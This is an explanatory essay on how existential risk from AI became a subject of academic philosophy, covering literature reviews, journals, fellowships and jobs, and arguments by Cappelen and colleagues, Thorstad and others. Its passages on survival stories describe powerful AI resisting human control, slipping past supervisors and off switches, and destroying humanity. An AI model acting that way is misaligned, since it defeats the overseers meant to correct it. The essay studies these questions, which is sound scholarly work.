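| Foundations | Definitions, methods, longtermism |
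| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control, military AI, present-day harms, the ethics of digital minds |
| Climate change | Catastrophic warming, and dangers in the responses to it |
| Governance | Global institutions, geoengineering |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, earlier outbreaks, how people perceive risk |
| Transhumanism | Enhancing people's morality, extending life |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in thinking about rare disasters |
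| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a catastrophe |
| Risk management and mitigation | Planning for crises, lessons from past disasters |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible misuse |

The literature on existential risk grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the largest topic, with climate change close behind. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's documents, which would be roughly 40 in 2023. The topics' shares have stayed fairly steady since 2010, so work on AI has grown at about the same pace as the field. The literature is still small, and the yearly totals include some documents that mention existential risk only in passing.

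Not every paper in the AI cluster argues that AI threatens human survival. Some say that the danger is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention. Others deal with more immediate problems, such as government officials' use of AI.

The references of the AI cluster overlap most with those of the Foundations cluster, and AI also comes up in nearly all the others. Jehn and colleagues attribute this to the field's history, as many of its early scholars were especially interested in AI. A referee who read the preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn and colleagues 2024), thought this potentially misleading, because Bostrom's 2002 paper has one paragraph on AI and a standard collection from 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, one chapter. In the referee's view, researchers came to focus on AI later, after studying it more. Jehn and colleagues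 keep the historical explanation in the published review, but they acknowledge that the 2002 paper had little to do with AI and say that the emphasis on AI has grown over time.

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications, and few authors live outside the rich countries of the OECD. About 75% of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names. Authorship is also heavily male in the AI cluster and closest to even in pandemics and biotechnology.

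The ten most prolific authors are all men. Seth Baum, co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, have published the most. Jehn and colleagues found that small groups of authors wrote most of the work on foundations and on food security, but they did not find this pattern in the papers on AI.

People in the field made both surveys. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2025 review, and two of its authors, Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, had worked on TERRA at CSER. The review's first referee noted that anyone repeating it would probably get slightly different results, because the team used their own judgement to label and select the clusters.

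### What the count misses

The clusters omit about half of the documents from the original search, either because they shared few references with the rest or because OpenAlex had incomplete reference lists for them. The omitted documents include Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and *The Era of Global Risk*. The team read the omitted documents and described the important ones separately.

The search also missed relevant work that never uses either phrase. It did not find a paper that Florian Jehn, the review's lead author, had written on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. Most research on nuclear war is also absent, because specialists had studied the subject for decades before anyone talked about existential risk and have had little reason to adopt the term.

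For AI, the largest gap is probably work outside academic publishing. Much of the technical research appears on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists whose posts OpenAlex does not index. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, who gathered AI alignment research from many sources and found only a small fraction in traditional academic outlets. AI's true share of the field's writing is therefore likely to be higher than a quarter. The count also stops in July 2024.

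### Publishing without a journal

Researchers can publish an idea in a forum post or working paper as soon as they have written it down, and readers can reply the same day. CSER has posted its regular progress reports on the EA Forum. When *Essays on Longtermism* came out, the forum opened a *Summary thread* (2025) where authors could summarise their chapters and list the questions they had left open, to help people choose an essay to respond to.

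Journals are much slower. Jehn and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, received the two referees' reports in January and March 2025, and published their review in July 2025. But the refereeing led to some improvements. The second referee asked for more on the movement against nuclear weapons, the field's most influential works and examples of policy, and the published version covers all three. Forum commenters can make the same kinds of suggestions, but the author is free to ignore them, and no editor sends the post to an independent reader.

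Forum posts are also hard to find. They do not appear in scholarly search engines, and Jehn and colleagues describe them as "essentially lost to everyone outside of these niche communities". Working papers are easier to find. PhilArchive lists at least one of GPI's with its series number and pages, as it would a journal article, so philosophers can come across it without visiting GPI's website. Jehn and colleagues would like more forum research to appear at least on preprint servers, which scholarly search engines cover. They also point to services such as The Unjournal, which arrange for experts to evaluate papers outside the usual journal system.

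## How did the subject enter academic philosophy?

Bostrom worked in Yale's philosophy department when he published *Existential Risks* in 2002, but the paper appeared outside the discipline's main journals. It was in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had started a few years earlier as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom guessed that so few people had studied the subject because many of the worst risks came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, the work was speculative and crossed disciplines, and people may not like thinking about something so depressing.

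AI was not yet his main worry. He listed ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly from most to least likely. The misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off, and a badly programmed superintelligence.

The next year, Bostrom (2003) devoted a six-page paper to superintelligence, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in a volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. The paper contains what became the subject's best-known example, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom still thought people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology.

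### Chalmers and the singularity

David Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness when he was invited to speak at the Singularity Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. He developed his talk into *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He wrote that academics had mostly ignored the intelligence explosion, perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavor", and that he wanted to bring it to philosophers' and scientists' attention.

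Chalmers set out the case as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as a human, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this in turn will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop the research, got in the way. For this argument, he measured intelligence only by how a system behaves, which let him put aside the old dispute about whether a machine can really think or understand.

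The rest of the article tied the idea to problems that philosophers already worked on. He asked whether a very intelligent machine would reason its way to good values, as a follower of Kant might hope, or whether values are independent of intelligence, as a follower of Hume would say. He also asked whether copies of people's minds on computers would be conscious, and whether they would be the same people. Human extinction was only one of the dangers he mentioned. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

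Chalmers gave the talk again in 2010 at a consciousness conference in Tucson. At a party there, he and Uziel Awret agreed to build a special issue of the journal around it, as Awret's *Introduction* (2012) relates. Awret received enough commentaries to fill two issues. In his reply to them, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), sorted most of the 26 articles by how likely their authors thought an intelligence explosion was. The last column shows where the nine academic philosophers among the authors fall:

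| Attitude to an intelligence explosion | Articles | Academic philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it likely | 4 | 0 |
| Leans that way, or discusses it with sympathy | 11 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 2 |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | 1 |
| Not placed by Chalmers | 1 | 1 |

These figures are weak evidence about philosophers in general, since Awret had invited many of the contributors and the others chose to submit. They also concern whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and someone can expect one without thinking it dangerous. Two AI researchers and an economist wrote the only three articles that dealt mainly with how to make it turn out well. Most of the philosophers wrote about consciousness, personal identity or whether the explosion would happen.

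The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the topic was a distraction from more important ones, such as people's dependence on the internet. David Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands free to think about the internet.

### From *Superintelligence* to ChatGPT

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more people than these articles did, helped by an endorsement from Elon Musk that Vice's *Simulated Universe Thinker Nick Bostrom Hasn't Stopped Believing* called a "platinum plug". The book was probably most useful to philosophers for its named theses, because they could write a paper attacking one of them without judging the whole forecast. Vold and Harris credit Bostrom with the first explicit statements of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence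 theses, in a 2012 paper and then in the book.

Philosophers are still publishing on existential risk from AI. Arvan's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running list of new work in philosophy, includes Leonard Dung's "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?" (*Analysis*, 2024) and "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), by three Oxford philosophers.

The subject also began to appear in academic handbooks, where students and teachers often look first. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter for a Cambridge handbook of AI, covers the control of superintelligent machines alongside nearer problems and the moral status of machines. Vold and Harris wrote a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. They attribute the renewed interest partly to the success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers,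 at playing games, recognising speech and faces, and generating images. They assess the reasoning about the risk rather than its odds, and philosophers can do this without being experts in AI.

Even so, the book did not quickly lead to a large literature in philosophy. When Vold and Harris looked for earlier attempts to set out the argument explicitly, the closest they found were Chalmers's article and a 2015 paper by John Danaher. The papers on danger from AI that GPI lists under philosophy go back only to 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could use, in November 2022.

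This timing suggests that technical progress mattered a great deal. Chalmers, an eminent supporter, had shown in 2010 how to turn the subject into ordinary philosophy, yet most philosophers left it alone for another decade. He wrote that year that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. After ChatGPT, philosophers could test some of their questions on existing systems. But a new source of funding arrived at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

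### A fellowship for philosophers

The money came through the Center for AI Safety, which wanted philosophers because the field's concepts were, according to its *About Us* page, "still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined". Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, offered doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers $60,000 each, plus student fees and help with housing, to work full time on conceptual problems in AI safety from January to August 2023.

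The Center had planned the fellowship before ChatGPT came out. Shortly before the fellowship began, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had met one of the Center's leaders, believed that the Center had relied mainly on FTX's charitable fund, which cancelled most of its grants. William D'Alessandro, one of the fellows, later explained in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy had paid for the fellowship instead. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023), a notice from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, puts the grant at $1,433,000 and dates it to February 2023, when the fellowship was already under way. The grant also covered a technical workshop and competition prizes.

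Several senior philosophers spoke to the fellows, including Peter Railton, Shelly Kagan, Lara Buchak and L. A. Paul. The fellows wrote eighteen papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. Some fellows came from quite different parts of philosophy. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's interests at Rutgers include the philosophy of language, the philosophy of religion and decision theory, and he had started turning to AI as a graduate student.

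An organiser wrote in the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* that they hoped to run the fellowship again the following year, but D'Alessandro understood that there would be no second round. Later schemes have required less time. In 2025, FIG's *AI Philosophy* offered postgraduates projects on philosophy and AI safety that took five to ten hours a week.

### Special issues and a new journal

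The fellowship also led to a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, one of the leading journals in general philosophy. Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's founder, edited it and asked for papers on AI safety by November 2023. Twenty-two articles, nearly all on that subject, appeared in the journal's seventh issue of 2025 and fill 584 pages. At least seven of the lead authors had been fellows, according to the contents list in the Digitale Bibliotheek, the catalogue of the Dutch national library.

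Publication took a long time. In May 2023, D'Alessandro released a draft of *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), a paper on whether AI systems that follow moral rules would be safe. A journal accepted it a year later and put it online in June 2024, but the printed volume is dated 2025.

Many of the articles, including Thornley's on the shutdown problem, turn a worry about AI into a problem that philosophers already knew how to handle. Adam Bales asks whether a very capable AI would have to conform to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Iason Gabriel approaches alignment through fairness between people with competing claims, and Ben Levinstein examines whether anyone can tell when a language model is lying. Referees could judge such papers by familiar standards without first deciding whether AI will destroy humanity. Sceptics could publish too,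 as David Thorstad did with "Against the singularity hypothesis". The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, also invites careful work arguing for and against these risks.

The issue on AI safety covers more than existential risk. Only one of the 22 titles contains the words "existential risk", and another article is about bias in machine learning. The opening article, *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), argues that the field should include all efforts to prevent harm from AI and should judge each on its merits.

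Other special issues overlap with the subject to different degrees. *The Monist*, one of the oldest philosophy journals in the United States, devoted an issue to existential risk in 2024, which included Greaves's survey of definitions. The issue covered existential risk as a whole, and the two articles that CSER announced from its current and former members were about the well-being of future people and climate change. *Philosophical Studies* had already run an issue on ethics, political philosophy and AI. Lazar (2024) announced it in March with eight papers, in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies*. That issue is mainly about AI in society rather than extinction.

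The same journal then invited papers on "superintelligent robots" for a special issue that Gordon edits with David Gunkel. In *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, Gordon (2025) extended the deadline to 31 October 2025. The full call, on the website of the Dutch research centre 4TU.Ethics and Technology, lists six groups of topics. One is control and alignment, another includes existential risks, and the rest cover matters such as the robots' rights and whether they could be persons.

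The journal that printed Bostrom's 2002 paper, now called the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, published a special issue in 2025 titled *Existential Threats and Other Disasters*. Its guest editors included the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp. Peter Singer, probably the best-known living moral philosopher, co-wrote the opening article, according to the Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Special Issue of JEET*. The issue also includes an article on artificial superintelligence by Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça.

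Guido Löhr, Vincent Müller and their colleagues founded a journal, *Philosophy of AI*, and a society of the same name at a conference in Erlangen, Germany, in December 2023. The journal's first volume came out in 2025, and it is free for authors and readers. Löhr writes in the opening editorial that universities have created new professorships, research centres and degrees in the philosophy of AI, which is "no longer a niche topic".

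Seven of the eleven articles and replies in that first volume are about existential risk. The volume opens with an article by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI. Four replies follow, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) answer their critics in *AI Survival Stories*. In another article, Andrea Sauchelli asks who counts as "us" when people talk about human extinction. Cappelen and Sauchelli both sit on the journal's advisory board.

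The volume is probably not typical of the field. The first talks listed in PhAI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), from the society's October 2025 conference, were about how language models store information, whether they have mental states and whether ChatGPT produces "bullshit". These journals also don't show how many philosophers take the danger seriously, because editors chose the topics and only people with something to say about them submitted papers.

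### University jobs

In the autumn 2023 hiring season, more than 20 advertisements on PhilJobs, the discipline's main jobs board, listed AI among the specialities that departments wanted. *The Demand for "AI & Philosophy" Hires & Expertise*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported the count and asked whether there were enough qualified people. A reader had told the site that very few philosophers had written dissertations on AI, and that top journals were asking a friend with no experience in the area to review papers on it.

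Editors and specialists partly answered the worry about refereeing. Emily Sullivan, who had handled AI papers in the philosophy of science for more than three years, replied that qualified referees were no harder to find there than in several other subfields. Catherine Stinson, by contrast, recalled reviewing more AI papers than she wanted to for several years, because she knew that few other people could do it competently. But by the time she wrote, about two years after the original post, she thought that many more people were qualified.

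Regina Rini compared the rush into AI ethics with bioethics in the 1970s, when organ transplants and in vitro fertilisation were in the news and departments hired people who were not yet fully trained. Bioethics then settled down, and most large departments still expect to have someone who can teach it. Rini predicted that AI ethics would follow the same course, with a shortage of trained people for about five years.

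Some of the demand for AI posts came from administrators rather than philosophers. Shay Allen Logan wrote that a dean was far more likely to approve a post connected with AI than one in almost any other part of philosophy, which meant that many of these posts might not otherwise have existed. Nick Byrd had published nothing on AI before winning a permanent-track job whose advertisement included AI ethics.

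Few of these jobs had much to do with human extinction. The count included any post that mentioned AI, and departments wanted people to teach subjects such as algorithmic bias, the nature of language models and the effects of automation on work. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies machine learning, told job-seekers that most of the pressing questions about AI had "nothing to do with singularity or existential threat speculation". Another commenter pointed out that many people in AI ethics found work on existential risk too speculative. The new posts do help the study of existential risk indirectly, because a department that hires someone in AI then has a person who can teach the subject and referee papers about it.

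### Jobs in AI companies

Companies have hired philosophers too. In March 2026, Daily Nous's *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* listed four at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind. Daily Nous did not present the list as complete.

Many of the people on the list also contribute to the academic literature on AI safety. Four of the nine were lead authors in the 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies*: Levinstein at Anthropic, and Bales, Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh at Google DeepMind. Robert Long, a former fellow of the Center for AI Safety who also wrote for the issue, now directs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have well-being. Philosophers who work on AI outside universities, like those within them, may be concerned with something quite different from extinction.

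By the summer of 2026, AI companies' hiring of philosophers had become a news story. Steinbauer (2026), in the *News* column of the magazine *Philosophy Now*, described a "jobs bonanza" and cited figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York showing that 5.1% of American philosophy graduates were unemployed in 2024, compared with 7% of computer science graduates. Steinbauer took this as a sign of strong demand for philosophers' skills. But the figures cover graduates in every kind of work, and the companies are known to employ dozens of philosophers at most, so their hiring can hardly explain the difference.

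## What do philosophers argue about it?

Philosophers now examine premise by premise the argument that AI endangers humanity, as Chalmers had hoped they would with the intelligence explosion. They disagree about how powerful AI will become, what would stop a very powerful AI from destroying humanity, and how much good lowering the risk does. Some have also examined the complaint, common in the press, that people discuss the subject too much.

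### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these is false. Cappelen and colleagues find two main ways for each premise to fail, and call the results survival stories:

1. Technical plateau: scientists never work out how to build AI that is powerful enough to threaten humanity.
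2. Cultural plateau: people ban the research, and the ban holds.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
4. Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

"Survive" here means last for a few thousand years. The word is used loosely, so humanity also fails to survive if its population collapses and stays low for thousands of years, or if AI leaves people unable to make meaningful choices about their lives.

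Some critics of AI companies say that language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their argument covers a long time frame, and that such obstacles might delay progress for decades, but hardly for millennia. They also doubt that the danger requires superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough.

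A ban would have to last just as long, and every government and company would be tempted to break it, since each would gain from powerful AI while everyone shared the risk. A bad accident might change people's minds, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and has not led to a general ban on the machines that cause it.

Humanity doesn't need AI to be kind, so alignment may look easier. An AI that cared only about some obscure branch of mathematics and left people alone would be enough. Cappelen and colleagues think developers would not be content with this. If a system flew off into space without harming anyone, developers would build another that stayed and made itself useful. AI systems would also compete with people for energy and materials, and might resist people's attempts to control them.

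Small risks add up even with oversight. Human supervisors make mistakes and off switches sometimes fail, so some danger gets past every safeguard. If the chance of disaster were only one in a thousand each year, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving three thousand years. Better AI could help people build better safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to sometimes outpace the safeguards, and one such period could be fatal.

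To estimate P(doom), they multiply the chances that the stories fail:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given that 1, 2 and 3 failed)

If each story has a 0.5 chance of failing, P(doom) is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. If each has a 0.9 chance of failing, it is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. The conditions matter because the third factor applies only in a world that has tried to ban dangerous AI and failed, and someone who is hopeful about alignment in general might be less hopeful about it in such a world.

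Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's estimates. The first four rows give the chance that each story succeeds if the ones above it have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
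| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist gives each story nine times the chance of failing that the strong optimist does, and so arrives at a P(doom) 6,561 times as high. Differences that seem reasonable at each step can therefore lead people to very different estimates of the overall risk.

Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless think that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% sure that one kind of plateau will save humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to get the risk below 5%, this person must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then work. The calculation shows what an optimist has to believe, but it doesn't prove the optimist wrong, because all the inputs are still guesses.

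### What the critics replied

Most writers on the subject assume that humanity will survive and look for ways it might end. Cappelen and colleagues instead assume that humanity will be destroyed and look for ways it could survive. They say this puts the burden of proof on people who are not worried. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes this reversal and thinks it leads to better-justified probabilities.

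Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that Cappelen and colleagues may have missed some survival stories, and that each omission makes the estimated P(doom) too high. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of them in sole control. Dung doubts that such a future always fits one of the four stories, because the systems might keep growing more powerful without limit. Cappelen and colleagues do mention AI systems that keep one another in check, but only briefly, as an extreme case of oversight.

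Adding a fifth survival story with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the bottom row of the table. The moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to about 3%, below the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues regard as a reasonable minimum. They accept that one could add a line for "other survival stories", but see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the strong optimist. That is probably right, but an added story could more easily undermine the 5% figure than the case against the strong optimist.

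Dung suggests using both methods. The older one lists the steps that lead to a catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities. It tends to give too low a figure because it leaves out other routes to disaster. The survival stories tend to give too high a figure, so the true probability should lie between the two. This works only if the probabilities used in each method are about right.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated the claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues respond by defending three of their challenges to alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's. One of their original reasons for this claim was that companies will build AI workers to promote the company's success, often at other people's expense. Svarc's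 objection has some force against that reason. Such AI workers would side with some people against others, as employees and soldiers already do, and a further argument is needed to show that AI systems would turn on everyone.

### Could safety work raise the risk?

Cappelen and colleagues also use the survival stories to suggest that preventing a small AI disaster could make a larger one more likely. They imagine that in 2030 an AI system tries to destroy a small city and a safety device stops it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research. By 2040 developers have built a much more powerful system, which gets past the old device and destroys humanity. Without the device, the city would have been destroyed, but the shock might have led to a ban in time.

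Cappelen, Hawthorne and Josh Dever had already argued that safety work may raise the risk, in a manuscript titled "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?". The argument depends on the doubtful assumptions that the smaller disaster would bring about a lasting ban and that safeguards would not improve enough in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it does not show that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since preventing one certainly saves lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They suggest instead that some safety researchers should prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They also see a reason to prefer making companies pay for harm over requiring them to have a licence beforehand, because licences prevent more accidents. Someone who thinks oversight is humanity's best hope should draw nearly the opposite conclusion and prevent every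 accident possible.

### Will AI improve itself explosively?

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI will reach a technical plateau, partly because it may improve itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that philosophers have been far too ready to believe that such self-improvement would be explosive. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will then get better at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people.

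An intelligence explosion requires extraordinarily fast growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most believers in an explosion expect faster growth than that. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Thorstad compares this with a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the population growth of the time to an infinite world population by 2026.

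Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. The first is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, so the burden of proof is on those who expect an explosion. This is fair, but it will not persuade someone who accepts Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines, because that person does not find the claim extraordinary.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. For every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put in far more money and labour.

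But if AI systems do the research, then the amount of research also grows as they improve. Bostrom's own formula helps to show what is at stake. He takes the rate at which intelligence grows to be the design effort that goes into it, divided by the difficulty of making further gains. Suppose that the effort is proportional to the intelligence of the AI systems, which we can call I:

| As I rises, further gains become | Growth of I is proportional to | Result |
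|---|---|---|
| Easier, in proportion to I | I<sup>2</sup> | Infinite in a finite time |
| No easier or harder | I | Exponential |
| Harder, in proportion to I | A constant | A steady climb, with no explosion |

Bostrom used the history of computing to argue for the first row. He supposed that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every eighteen months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen enormously, and that doubling hardware does not amount to doubling intelligence. If he is right, this history supports the last row or something slower.

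Chalmers relied on the claim that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent design. He pointed out that Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when many easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

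Thorstad's third reason is that bottlenecks slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the remaining tenth cannot go any faster, the whole process speeds up only tenfold. Self-improving AI would still have to wait for people to mine materials, build factories and generate power. The fourth reason is that physical limits eventually stop any growth. For example, the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Everyone agrees that limits exist, so they count against an explosion only if AI reaches them before it far surpasses people.

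Thorstad's fifth reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for games, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad could reply that the odds of winning do not measure intelligence, but then it is unclear why ratings should.

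Most of Thorstad's evidence about research productivity comes from people working on chips, drugs and crops. AI systems that do AI research provide a more direct test, and such systems now exist. Cappelen and colleagues note that self-improvement is an active goal in machine learning, and cite a running list of AI systems that have helped to improve AI. These examples confirm the first step towards an explosion, which Thorstad never denied. His argument depends on how the effort needed for each further gain changes as AI takes over more of the work. An AI that does the work of a hundred engineers speeds up research once. To start an explosion, it would have to keep finding improvements, over many rounds, that more than make up for the growing difficulty of the next ones. Even impressive success on individual research tasks is little evidence that an AI could do this.

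If Thorstad is right, AI could still be dangerous, since the basic argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. But he thinks its defenders then have more to prove. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react, so it is less obvious that one system would dominate the world. A less powerful AI might also cause enormous damage without being able to destroy humanity, just as even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all the world's nuclear weapons would probably fail. Cappelen and colleagues try to answer this point by describing millions of human-level systems running the economy, though they only sketch how that would end in humanity's destruction. Finally, if the danger is far off, it may be better to leave it to later generations, who will know more and have more money.

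### How much is it worth to lower the risk?

Many longtermists think that the risk of an existential catastrophe is high and that lowering it does an astronomical amount of good. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the first belief counts against the second, though the two seem to support each other.

He begins with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Every century in which humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this century and the next with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is the sum

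v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 0.8v/0.2, or 4v, so the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century.

Suppose that someone removes this century's risk completely, but humanity still faces the same risk in every later century. Since humanity is sure to survive this century, every term in the sum loses one factor of (1 − r), and the total becomes v/r. With r at 20%, that is 5v. The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r, which equals v whatever the risk. If the risk is 0.1% a century, for example, the future is worth 999v before and 1,000v after.

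The answer is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and can expect another 999v, or 1,000v in all. The 20% risk lowers the expected value to 800v, so removing it is worth 200v.

| Risk in later centuries | Value of the future with a 20% risk this century | Value with no risk this century | Gain |
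|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 5v | v |
| 0.1% | 800v | 1,000v | 200v |

The dispute is therefore about whether the risk will fall, how soon and how far. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis", after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, for the view that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. The timing matters as much as the size of the drop. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v. The same cut is worth 2.8v if the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries, and only 0.1v if it stays there for fifty, because humanity would then almost certainly not survive until the safe period.

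Other changes to the model do less to strengthen the case for reducing risk. In one version, Thorstad lets the value of each century grow with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth only 4.5v. In another version, with the same 20% risk, an action that lowers the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth less than v. In both cases the action is worth much more if the initial risk is low, so pessimism about the risk weakens the case for it.

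MacAskill and Pummer calculated that lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would save a thousand future lives, assuming a billion people in each of ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is instead a constant 20% a century, a humanity that survives this century can expect to last five centuries in all, including this one. The same action then saves about 0.0005 of a life.

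Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a safer future and finds none of them strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad questions how this would happen, and argues that even complete unity among nations could make them care at most about twenty times as much about the danger as some large countries already should. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, which drives the risk towards zero. In that model the danger comes from consumption, but the people most worried about extinction think it comes from new technology. Even technology meant to make people safer can be dangerous, since a device for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Some people hope that settling other planets would protect humanity. This might work against asteroids, but a few colonists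 on Mars would be unlikely to defeat a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

A fourth reason matters most here. An AI that shares human goals might itself end the dangerous period by preventing wars, stopping engineered diseases and controlling other AI systems. Thorstad mentions this only in a footnote, where he says that it raises too many questions for one paper. Many of the people who fear AI most also have the greatest hopes for it, so they can easily reply with this reason. But Cappelen and colleagues expect the danger from powerful AI to persist for thousands of years, and anyone who agrees with them has little reason to expect a safe period after this century.

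The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies differently. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Uncertainty does favour the longtermists here. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%, should value removing this century's risk at 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v. For Thorstad's conclusion to hold, we would have to be fairly confident that no safer future is coming, rather than just find the arguments for one inconclusive.

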